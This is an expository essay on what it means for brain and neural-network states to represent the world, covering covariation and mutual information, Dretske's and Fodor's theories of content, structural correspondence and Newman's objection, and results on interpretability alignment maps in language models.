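# When an internal model of the world is a representation, and what the signals in a learning system mean

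## Signals, models and the question of what they stand for

A representation is a state or structure that stands for something else, as a map stands for a stretch of country. Neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists all apply the word to states inside brains and machines, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. A common example comes from electrode recordings of a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, made while the animal runs through a maze. Some cells there, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one part of the maze, and a researcher can work out where the rat is from the firing of many such cells together. The researcher then writes that the pattern of firing represents the rat's position.

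When a researcher reports that a pattern of activity in a rat's place cells represents the rat's position, anyone who has the recordings can confirm that the pattern varies with position. It is harder to check whether the pattern represents position. Papers on place cells routinely speak of the representation of space, as Vilarroya (2017) noted in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, yet there is no widely accepted view of what it is for a nervous system to represent something. Perhaps "represents" just means "varies with", and the researcher could use the plainer phrase without losing anything. If it means more than that, it should be possible to say what else it means and how to look for it in a rat.

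Scientists seem confident that the brain represents things but strikingly hesitant to say that any particular brain activity does. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. A very large majority in each field agreed that cognition involves representations. But when asked whether brain activity that responded to pictures of faces represented them, the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed. They preferred to say that it responded to the faces or processed them. Favela and Machery took this as a sign that the concept is imprecise, and they discuss reforming it or dropping it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary published under the same title, objected that the design does not suit that goal and that the conclusion rests on an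 implausible assumption about scientific concepts. The survey's descriptions were also short, which alone might lead a careful scientist to withhold judgement.

### Vehicle and content

A signal is a physical state in a system that varies and can affect what happens next. Examples include a train of spikes along a nerve and an activation, which is the number that one unit of an artificial neural network passes to others. This definition leaves open whether a signal represents anything.

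If a signal represents something, its vehicle is the physical state or structure that does the representing, and its content is what the vehicle represents about the world. According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, so that there is a condition under which it is accurate. For a rat in a maze, the vehicle is a pattern of neural firing, and its content, if it has one, might be that the rat is in the east arm. The pattern would then be accurate when the rat is in the east arm, but would misrepresent the rat's location if it occurred in the west arm, because it would still have that content and the content would be false.

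Only the vehicle has causal effects inside the system. Egan illustrates this with an adding machine in which two physical states together cause a third. A "realization function" maps the machine's physical states to numerals, and an "interpretation function" maps each numeral to a number. The machine adds if, whenever the first two states stand for *n* and *m*, the state they cause stands for *n* + *m*, so that the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. An engineer could trace every step of this process without mentioning a number, because only the interpretation function introduces numbers. For brains, most of the problem is saying what would justify choosing one interpretation function over another.

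AI researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to the distinction for people who study the insides of neural networks, collects examples. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", which treats features as parts of the network. Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 of an ideal neuron that fires only when a feature such as the colour red or a dog's snout is present, which treats features as things in the picture. Using one word for both obscures the difference between asking whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, which is about content, and asking which units or layers do the representing, which is about vehicles. The two questions may need quite different methods.

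Words have vehicles and contents too, but they get their contents from the people who use and read them, and a rat's brain has no obvious equivalent. The ink marks "fly" stand for flies because English speakers use them that way, and a blueprint shows a builder where to raise a wall because the builder can read it. The firing of place cells also has a reader, the researcher with the electrodes, but rats found their way around long before anyone recorded from them, so the researcher's reading can hardly be what gives the pattern a content for the rat. Imagining a smaller reader inside the brain does not help, since one would then have to explain how that reader's own states got their content. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, cites the philosopher William Ramsey's point that a good account has to show how a brain state can do the job of representing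 when no other part of the brain is consciously reading it.

Another reason not to start from language comes from research on how children learn to speak. Favela and Machery quote a view from that research that human utterances are about things because the mental states that came before language were already about things. If that is right, the content of those states cannot depend on conventions for using words.

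### The permissive view and two demands against it

The simplest account of the rat, which we can call the permissive view, is that any internal structure that tracks or mirrors the world thereby represents it.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes tracking alone as the least restrictive of three ways in which researchers think about representation. At this level, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of those data. Baker and colleagues think that different levels suit different projects, and they do not regard the stricter ones as more correct. One advantage of the permissive view is that it applies in the same way to a brain and to a machine. Another is that it is measurable, since a researcher can record the state of the world and the internal state many times and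 check whether one depends on the other.

It is also close to how engineers talk. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that "representation" in machine learning usually means an internal encoding of data that a model can use. A well-known 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues described deep learning as a set of "representation-learning methods". An engineer can call the activity in a network's hidden layers (those between input and output) a representation of the input and ask which representations are better for a task, without first arguing over whether they really are representations.

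Philosophers mostly require more than this. Their two most common requirements are that a representation can be wrong and that it functions *as* a representation in the system.

According to Favela and Machery, the possibility of error is one of the few things philosophers of representation agree on. Smoke carries information about a fire and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but neither can misrepresent. If someone sees smoke from a stage machine and infers a fire, the mistake is theirs, and it would be odd to attribute it to the smoke. Baker and colleagues describe a case in which it seems much more natural to attribute the error to an internal state. A person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes at first reaches left for an object on the right. It seems that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet its states depend on the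 scene as reliably as before and carry the same amount of information about it, so covariation alone gives no reason to call them wrong.

Part of the difficulty is that an error happens on one occasion, while covariation is defined over many. Suppose someone is shown a line tilted 30 degrees and reports 25. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, expect the explanation to be either that the person's brain activity on that trial represented 25 degrees or that something interfered between that activity and the report. Stating the first explanation requires a rule that assigns a specific tilt to each pattern of activity, and knowing how well patterns and tilts go together on average does not supply one.

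A defender of the permissive view could explain away any apparent error by redescribing what the state stands for, but then the state would fit the world whatever happened, and so would not represent the world as being one way rather than another. Landau and Keren discuss an example in the style of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a horse in poor light triggers the brain activation that dogs normally trigger. The defender could say that the activation stands for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and so was accurate.

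But the demand is clearer to philosophers than to the people who make the recordings. One part of the Favela and Machery survey described a brain area that normally responded to faces but once responded to a house. The neuroscientists and psychologists were generally unwilling to call this a misrepresentation.

*Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey 2007) gives the best-known statement of the second demand, which it calls the "job-description challenge". The challenge is to explain how a physical state actually serves as a representation in the system that contains it. Ramsey thinks philosophers neglected this because they were so busy with a different problem, how a state that is assumed to be a representation gets its particular content. On this view, a theory of content is only part of a theory of representation.

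The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but, as Ward reports Ramsey's argument, we would not say that its role is to represent them. Ramsey holds that the same is true of many states in theories of the brain and of artificial neural networks, which respond to a stimulus and pass the effect along, and could just as well be called "relays". By the permissive standard, one's heart rate represents one's level of excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight, as Baker and colleagues observe. If all of these count, we learn almost nothing about what is special in brains by learning that they contain representations. But a job description could also be so demanding that it excludes states which scientists usefully treat as having content, so Ward calls the requirement a "Goldilocks Constraint".

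Ward notes that several philosophers find Ramsey's dismissal of simple detectors too quick, and that one of them, Robert Rupert, denies that a scientific notion of representation has to fit the everyday one. *Representation Re-construed* defends detectors by adding the background condition that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This condition rules out many of the silly examples, but it also seems to exclude machines, unless scientists construe them as organisms too.

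### Four cases

Suppose a thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the air warms and, past a set point, opens a switch and turns off the heating. The bend tracks temperature, and the behaviour of the whole device depends on it, which is more than one can say for a tree ring. Now hold a candle under the strip. The heating goes off in a cold room. One could say that the strip misrepresented the temperature of the room, or that it responded quite correctly to the warm air around it, and nothing in the mechanism obviously favours either description. (Whether such a device must contain a model of what it controls is a separate dispute.)

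The frog example is harder to dismiss because the frog has something to lose. When a fly passes, a state in the frog's brain triggers a snap of the tongue. Egan lists three contents that philosophers have proposed for this state: *fly*, *frog food*, and *small dark moving thing*. The choice determines what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a small dark pellet rolled past it, the state is accurate if it means *small dark moving thing* but wrong if it means *fly* or *frog food*. Egan therefore holds that content must be definite if error is to be possible, because without a definite condition for accuracy we can't say when the frog has failed to meet it.

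The rat's place cells together cover the whole maze, which is why neuroscientists speak of a map and not just a signal that goes up and down. The rat therefore illustrates the other half of the permissive view, that an internal structure represents something by mirroring its layout. Researchers also interpret some place-cell activity in rodents as imagined routes that the animal has not travelled, and the content of such activity can hardly come from the animal's current location.

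The last case is the language model, a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. A pure language model receives only text. Its sentences have meaning for the people who read them, but that does not settle whether the activations inside the network have any content for the network itself. Those activations may correlate with the things the text is about, such as cities or dogs, though the network has had no contact with either. The network also did not evolve, and Landau and Keren point out that a theory which bases content on evolutionary history alone will have difficulty accounting for such a system.

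### Three questions

The permissive view tries to say in one sentence what makes a structure inside a system a representation, if tracking or mirroring the world is not enough. The thermostat and the frog raise difficulties for this view from the start.

Signals arrive without labels, which raises the question of how they get their content. A spike in the frog's optic nerve is much like any other spike, and nothing in it identifies a fly. A language model receives strings of numbers that stand for pieces of text, without an explanation of what the text is about. A researcher can add labels afterwards, but the system has no access to them.

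Finally, one can ask whether a system can represent or know about anything beyond its signals. A frog's brain gets all its information through its sense organs, for example from light falling on its retina. Someone might conclude that the brain's states can only be about that stimulation, not about flies. Someone else might accept that the states are about flies but doubt that a system in this position, even one much cleverer than a frog, could be justified in believing that flies exist.

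All three questions concern content, which is distinct from felt experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the example of seeing a ripe strawberry as red. The experience is accurate, and there is also something it is like to have it. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Some hold that the felt character of an experience reduces to a kind of content, and others that it is an intrinsic property of the experience. A further group argues that conscious thoughts have a feel of their own that helps determine what they are about. If this last group is right, content and felt experience may eventually have to be studied together. But one can ask whether the state in the frog's brain was accurate without first deciding what, if anything, it is like to be a frog.

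## Carrying information about the world

Covariation is the statistical dependence of an internal state on a state of the world, and much of the appeal of the permissive view is that researchers can measure it. The usual measure is mutual information, which comes from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s. It compares how often a state of the world *x* and a signal *r* actually occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

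I(X; R) = Σ p(x, r) · log₂ ( p(x, r) / (p(x) · p(r)) )

The sum runs over every pairing of *x* and *r*, and the result is in bits. Suppose a fly is in front of a frog half the time, and one of the frog's cells is right about this 90% of the time. It fires on 90% of the occasions when there is a fly and stays silent on 90% of the occasions when there isn't. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

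| | Fly | No fly |
|---|---|---|
| Cell fires | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cell silent | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the cell's firing were independent of flies, every entry would be 0.25. So the two common combinations each contribute 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.382 bits, and the two rare ones each contribute 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.116 bits. The total is about 0.53 bits. A perfect cell would score 1 bit, and a cell that fired at random would score 0.

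A second cell might be wrong 90% of the time, firing mostly when there is no fly. Its table has the same two rows in the opposite order, so the sum is again 0.53 bits. Mutual information depends only on how reliably signals and states of the world go together, so it is the same for an accurate signal and a systematically mistaken one. Calling the second cell "wrong" assumes that its firing means *fly*, but a frog whose tongue shot out whenever that cell fell silent would eat just as well.

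The person in prism glasses who reaches the wrong way is like the second cell, except that there are many locations instead of two states. If the wearer later learns to reach correctly with the glasses still on, the pattern at the eye will carry the same information as before, but the arm will respond to it differently.

### Information as a guarantee

Mutual information is also an average over many occasions, and an average isn't about anything in particular. The philosopher Fred Dretske remarks in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) that there is no meaningful average of the information that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the information that one's daughter is getting married. He wanted an account of the content of a single signal, and proposed one in the 1981 book that the précis condenses.

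On this account, a signal carries the information that something is so if and only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but would be less than 1 without the signal. A fuel gauge carries the information that some petrol is left only if its reading guarantees it. The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have given the same reading if the other room had been cold.

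Dretske gives three reasons for demanding a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is red and the information that it is round, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that it is red and round, since the probability of both could be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even though every link passed the threshold. Lastly, information is supposed to be able to give us knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

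The frog's first cell carries 0.53 bits about flies, but by this standard it never carries the information that a fly is present, because the probability of a fly is only 90% when the cell fires.

The spring in a gauge could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with the gauge, so one might worry that no real signal would pass. Dretske replies that we always assess information against background conditions that we treat as fixed, just as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules in it. He admits that the choice of background is partly pragmatic. This reply works well enough for weak springs, but less clearly for errors with no identifiable source. In *Probability and Information*, a commentary on Dretske, Suppes (1983) argues that such errors persist whatever we do to eliminate them, and that a proper theory of observation has to treat them as irreducibly probabilistic.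 A noisy nerve cell seems to be such a case, and it is hard to see which background condition we could hold fixed so that its firing would guarantee what it signals.

Even where the guarantee holds, a signal can't carry false information. A cell's firing carries the information that there is a fly only if there is a fly. Dretske accepts this, and says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so a belief's content can't simply be the information it carries.

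### The disjunction problem

The same difficulty arises for any theory on which a state means whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1984, and it is now called the disjunction problem.

In the earlier example, dogs normally trigger a brain state, D, that a horse in poor light also triggers. If D means whatever reliably causes it, then it means *dog or horse in poor light*, and a person who takes such a horse for a dog has made no mistake. The same applies to foxes at a distance, stuffed dogs or a dose of LSD, since each new cause of D becomes part of what D means.

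Choosing the candidate that D makes most probable does not help. Suppose the person meets 90 dogs, all of which trigger D, and 40 badly lit horses, 10 of which also trigger it. When D occurs, the probability of a dog is 0.9, and the probability of a dog or a badly lit horse is 1. A disjunction is never less probable than one of its parts, so this rule never selects *dog* over *dog or badly lit horse*.

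We could instead ask which candidate makes D most probable. All of the dogs trigger D, but only 100 of the 130 dogs and horses combined do (about 77%), so this test favors *dog*. But if some badly lit dogs failed to trigger D, *dog in good light* would make D more probable than *dog* does. Robert Rupert, who defends a theory along these lines, avoids this problem by allowing only natural kinds as candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* suggests that his theory faces a different problem, because a small child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig.

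Another question is how far back along the causal chain the content lies. A dog affects D only through a pattern on the retina, and that pattern is usually a better predictor of D than the dog is. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this the distality problem, and ask whether a theory that uses only probabilities and causal order could solve both it and the disjunction problem. They examined eight such theories and 240 combinations of them. Some solve one problem and some solve the other, but none solves both. A further theory built on mutual information also fails.

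Part of the reason is easy to state. If the dog makes no difference to D once the retinal pattern *p* is given, then the amount by which a dog raises the probability of D equals the amount by which *p* raises it, multiplied by

( Pr(p | dog) − Pr(p) ) / ( 1 − Pr(p) )

This fraction is less than 1 unless dogs always produce *p*, so theories that assign content by the strongest effect on D favour the retina over the dog. Roche and Sober found one odd-looking formula, which squares the probabilities, that passes both tests, but it fails under the natural assumption that dogs and badly lit horses each make D more likely. They conclude only that nobody has yet made the programme work, not that it is hopeless.

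### A learning period and a dependence between causes

Dretske himself explained how error is possible by distinguishing the period when a state acquires its content from the period afterwards. A child learning what birds are sees examples and counterexamples, and is corrected, until a structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. That structure then has the function of carrying this information. When the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure occurs without carrying that information, and the child has a false belief. Dretske compares the structure to blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, even where a careless mapmaker has put a lake in the wrong place.

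Fodor objected that nothing marks the moment when learning stops, since children go on getting words right and wrong for years. The more serious objection is that an aeroplane that fools the child the day after the lessons end would presumably have fooled the child the day before, so we could equally say that the child learned to respond to *bird or aeroplane that looks like one*. We can't rule this out by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach *bird*, because that intention is itself a state with content, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain. Dretske could say that the correction matters and the intention behind it does not, but he would then have to explain what makes a response correct without mentioning what anyone meant. In later work he relied more on the functions that states acquire.

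A version of the learning proposal looks more promising for artificial networks, because we know exactly how people trained them. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, discusses a classifier that labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after someone has altered it in ways no human can see. The network's state could mean *gibbon*, or it could mean *gibbon or picture altered in this way*. Poldrack answers that training minimised errors in classifying objects, so the response is an error by that objective. That seems right, but the picture counts as a panda only because people labelled the training pictures and would label this one "panda", so the state's content still depends on the teacher's intention. This is no problem for an engineer, who only needs to know whether the network does what people want, but it leaves open whether the state would have a content if there were no labellers.

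Fodor's alternative, asymmetric dependence, doesn't need a training period. D means *dog* if it is a law that dogs cause D, and if everything else that causes D does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Horses in poor light trigger D because they look like dogs and dogs trigger D. If dogs stopped triggering D, horses would stop too. But if better glasses stopped the person from mistaking horses for dogs, dogs would still trigger D. The proposal also covers causes that involve no mistake, as when the question "What kind of animal is called Fido?" makes someone think of a dog. Fodor adds that the dependence has to hold at a given time and not just in the system's history. Otherwise a dog's salivation would mean *food*, because a bell makes a conditioned dog salivate only because food used to follow the bell.

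The main objection is that it is mysterious why such dependences should hold. D is a pattern of firing in the brain, and many things could presumably produce it even if dogs could not. An electrode, for example, could trigger it directly. If electrodes can trigger nearly any brain state this way, hardly any brain state meets Fodor's condition. The obvious explanation for why horses cause D only because dogs do is that D means *dog* and people mistake horses for dogs, but this assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

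Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, also argues that Fodor's theory only appears to be an alternative to the theories Fodor criticised. The dependence holds only if there is some possible situation, not too different from ours, in which dogs cause D and nothing else does. Fodor had objected that the other theories assume one can pick out such a situation without already mentioning content, and Boghossian thinks Fodor's theory has the same problem.

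Fodor's reply about the retina is that, given enough background knowledge, almost any glimpse, sound or smell can make a person think of a cow, so there is no definite list of stimulations for the thought to mean. This is fairly plausible for people but less so for a frog, whose snap may depend on a fairly narrow range of patterns on the retina.

### Where information is enough

Another problem with mutual information is that it is symmetric. The frog's cell and the fly each carry 0.53 bits about the other, but nobody thinks the fly represents the cell. If mutual dependence is why heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight, then excitement also represents heart rate and past sunlight represents the leaves. Baker and colleagues note that this conception makes causes into representations of their effects. Dretske requires a lawful connection, which rules out coincidences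 but not these cases. Poldrack gives an example that looks even more like a brain. Beta cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity strikingly similar to that of neurons, yet few philosophers would say that they represent blood sugar in the way thoughts represent things.

The abundance of correlations can also mislead researchers in practice. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks have more possible spurious correlations between their activations and the properties a researcher is looking for. Earlier work found that the internal states of different large models grow more alike as the models improve. Many of these similarities disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for size.

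Still, much good research needs no stronger notion of representation than carrying information. There is usually little point in calling an internal state a representation of a feature of the world if it does not depend on that feature at all. Baker and colleagues describe one account from machine learning in which the best encoding for a task keeps all the task-relevant information in the input and discards the rest. An engineer can measure how close a network comes to this and bring it closer. Landau and Keren require more of claims about what large models represent, but they agree that the looser notion has served engineering well.

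Careful measurement can partly address the disjunction problem. One region on the underside of the brain responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, and many neuroscientists took it to be specialised for faces. Gauthier and colleagues found in 1999 that it also responded when bird-watchers looked at birds and car experts looked at cars, which suggested that it might handle expert recognition in general. Since nearly everyone is an expert on faces, the two hypotheses are hard to separate. Poldrack describes a method for such cases that fits a statistical model containing all the rival features and estimates how much each one improves the prediction of neural activity. The method can compare only the features that researchers think to include. Engelhard and colleagues (2019) applied it to dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze, and found that the neurons tracked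 many more features than earlier theories had predicted.

Measurements on the frog would quickly rule out most proposed contents, such as the temperature of the pond, if the signal turned out not to depend on them. It would be harder to separate *fly* from *small dark moving thing* in a pond where almost every small dark moving thing is a fly, but a researcher could test this by rolling pellets past the frog. If the signal fires as readily for pellets as for flies, it covaries better with small dark moving things than with flies, and perhaps better still with a pattern on the retina. If the signal represents whatever it covaries with best, a frog that eats pellets has represented everything correctly.

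## Sharing the structure of the world

Covariation connects internal states to states of the world one at a time. But the rat's place cells are also related to one another, and these relations could match the layout of the maze.

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to things in the world under which relations among the former match relations among the latter. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, adopts a formal definition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation that holds between some pairs of vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, and let H be a relation that holds between some pairs of things in the world. V on the vehicles corresponds to H on the things if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things and, for every i and j,

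V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

"Onto" means that at least one vehicle maps to each of the things. If exactly one vehicle maps to each, the mapping is an isomorphism. The looser term "homomorphism" also covers mappings in which two vehicles map to the same thing.

Suppose the maze is a straight corridor with a nest at one end, water in the middle and food at the other end. The rat has a place cell for each location (*a* for the nest, *b* for the water and *c* for the food). H is the relation between locations that are next to each other, and V is the relation between cells that tend to activate each other.

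| Cells | Activate one another? | Places | Next to one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | yes | nest, water | yes |
| *b*, *c* | yes | water, food | yes |
| *a*, *c* | no | nest, food | no |

The answers agree in every row, so V corresponds to H. There are six ways to pair three cells with three places, and one other pairing works equally well: *a* with the food, *b* with the water and *c* with the nest. So the structure alone does not determine which end of the corridor *a* stands for. Covariation could settle that, since *a* fires when the rat is at the nest.

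Real place cells seem to have a structure of this kind. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections. In several models of route planning, the network can run "offline", when the rat's current position is not driving it, and the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

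### What a map can do that a detector cannot

The frog's cell is a detector, which responds to flies when they are present. But if activity in a rat's brain can spread from *a* to *b* to *c*, then while the rat is at the nest its brain could register that the food is two steps away and that the water is on the route, though neither is present. A cell that fired only at the food would not help with this until the rat reached the food.

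The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that thinking works roughly by using a small-scale model of the world in the head. An animal with such a model could try out actions on it and discard the bad ones before doing anything. One of Craik's examples of a model was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea. It adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and because the tides also behave like a sum of oscillations, it predicts the height of the water.

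Chris Swoyer calls this use of a model "surrogative reasoning". In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), he argues that the structure a representation shares with its target matters because it lets us draw conclusions about the target by reasoning about the representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* requires every account of scientific representation to explain how such reasoning is possible. For example, a good account should explain how a doctor can learn about a patient's bones by examining an X-ray.

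Robert Cummins gives an example that involves no reasoner. A toy car drives through a winding track with no way to sense the walls. Inside it, a pin moves along a slot in a card as the wheels turn, and the bends in the slot steer the car. If the slot matches the track and the pin starts in the right place, the car gets through. With the card for a different track, it would hit a wall soon after the slot stopped matching the track. Since the car can't detect bends, the match between the slot and the track explains its success.

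The slot and the track are both spatial, but two systems can correspond without both being spatial. Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie describe the correspondence as a resemblance between relations, where physical relations among the parts of one system preserve some of the organisation of the other. The place cells do not need to lie in a row in the brain, as long as some physical relation among them has the same pattern as the corridor.

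Maps also seem to allow for error in a way that covariation does not. If *a* and *c* came to activate one another, the rat's map would contain a shortcut that the corridor lacks, so it would be wrong about one pair of places and right about the other two. But the map can be wrong only if something has already settled which cells correspond to which places, and which relation among the cells corresponds to adjacency. Otherwise we could always find something else that the altered map fits perfectly.

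### Newman's argument

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that a claim of this kind has almost no content, because any collection of things has any structure you like, provided there are enough of them.

The proof is short. Start with some vehicles and a relation V among them. Take any other collection with the same number of members, and pair the vehicles with the members one-to-one in any way at all. Call this pairing g. Now define a relation R on the new collection by carrying V across:

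R(g(vᵢ), g(vⱼ)) if and only if V(vᵢ, vⱼ)

This is the condition for a structural correspondence, with g in place of f and R in place of H. It holds because we defined R to satisfy it.

This applies to a teaspoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat. We can pair *a* with the teaspoon, *b* with the Moon and *c* with the hat, and let R hold between the teaspoon and the Moon and between the Moon and the hat, but not between the teaspoon and the hat. Under R, these objects have the same structure as the corridor, so the rat's three cells mirror them as exactly as they mirror the nest, the water and the food. Three objects make three pairs, and a relation like "next to" either holds or fails for each pair, so there are eight possible patterns. Any three objects have all eight, each under a different relation.

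So if we know only that *some* relation gives the external world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains. Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928, which readers have usually taken as a concession. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the letter is missing a crucial "not", and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge.

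The argument does not show that all claims about shared structure are trivial. Newman says that a claim about structure is important when it concerns a given, definite relation, and the claim about the rat can meet this condition. Suppose that cells *a*, *b* and *c* are each matched to the place where they fire, that V holds between cells that activate each other, and that H holds between places that are next to each other. Then only one of the eight possible patterns among the cells is correct. With ten places there would be 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns, so a researcher who found the correct pattern among the cells would have good reason to think the match was no accident.

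Newman's argument therefore threatens a theory that leaves the mapping and the relations open, as the permissive view does when it counts any mirroring as representation. With a paper map, the legend and the people who use the map settle both. Kieval notes in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that in most accounts of scientific models based on similarity or shared structure, modellers likewise specify which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the target. A rat's brain has no legend or users of this kind.

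### Rocks and walls that compute

Hilary Putnam and John Searle reached a similar result about computation. Egan's adding machine needs a function that maps its physical states to numerals, and if any function is allowed, a rock can also count as an adding machine.

Putnam's version, from 1988, is roughly as follows. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly as it warms or cools, so at four successive moments it is in four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. We can define state A as "r₁ or r₃" and state B as "r₂ or r₄". The rock then passes through A, B, A, B, and each state leads to the next by ordinary physical causes. The same method works for any finite sequence of states. In the early 1990s, Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same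 structure as the program. He concluded that computation is something an observer assigns to an object, not a physical feature of it.

The usual reply is that running a program also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 if someone had typed 2 + 4. Putnam's mapping covers only the four moments we used to build it, not what the rock would have done otherwise. David Chalmers argued in 1996 that this reply is not quite enough for programs without inputs, since any object that contains a clock and a dial would still count as running all of them. He therefore also required that separate parts of the physical system correspond to separate parts of the program's state.

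These requirements seem to rule out rocks and walls. Neural network researchers have a test with much the same requirements, but a 2025 theorem shows that it is still too easy to pass.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate value. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, then replaces the part of the activation thought to hold this value in the first run with the same part from the second. If the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap, this counts as evidence that it uses the algorithm. The proportion of swaps for which the two answers match is called the "interchange intervention accuracy".

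Usually no single unit holds the value, so the researcher first needs an "alignment map", a reversible function that recodes a layer's activations into new variables. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in practice means rotating or reflecting the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

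1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. If a layer retains everything about the input, a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate value from that layer. And if each output has some activation that leads to it, the map can turn a swapped value into an activation that gives the required answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that both assumptions are realistic but accept that some networks violate at least one.

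Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data, because a proof that the maps exist does not show that anyone could find them. In the first task, a small three-layer network was given four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether "are the first two the same?" has the same answer as "are the last two the same?" It did this with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the match to an algorithm that makes both comparisons separately was much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most flexible maps achieved a match of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. The match to another algorithm, which copies the first list and works from there, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were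 too small for that algorithm.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. The largest model began to get the task right only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers gave near-perfect results both before and throughout training.

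These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model can't, so the ability to sort out the names must have come largely from the map, which was itself a trained neural network. A further test supports this, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes in some other way, but if they allow any map, they learn very little about the network from finding one that works.

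### Restricting the relations and the mapping

An obvious response to all these arguments is that some relations are gerrymandered and should not count. Newman considered this and distinguished "real" relations from "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. The relation R on the teaspoon, the Moon and the hat is fictitious. But labelling things makes it easy to replace a fictitious relation with a real one. Label the teaspoon α, the Moon *m* and the hat β. Now "has a label from a different alphabet" holds between the Moon and each of the others, but not between the teaspoon and the hat. This relation is silly but not fictitious, and it has the same structure as the corridor. Russell could have insisted on *important* relations, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all one knows about them is which things they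 connect.

Neuroscientists are in a better position than Russell because they can find out which relations have causes and effects. O'Brien and Opie's condition that the internal relations be physical would exclude the labels. But this restriction needs an account of what makes a relation natural. If it also applies to relations in the world, it could exclude some that creatures apparently do represent, such as rank in a troop of monkeys or the price of a meal. The restriction is also too permissive. Three pebbles in a row represent nothing, even though they have the structure of the corridor under the natural relation of being next to each other.

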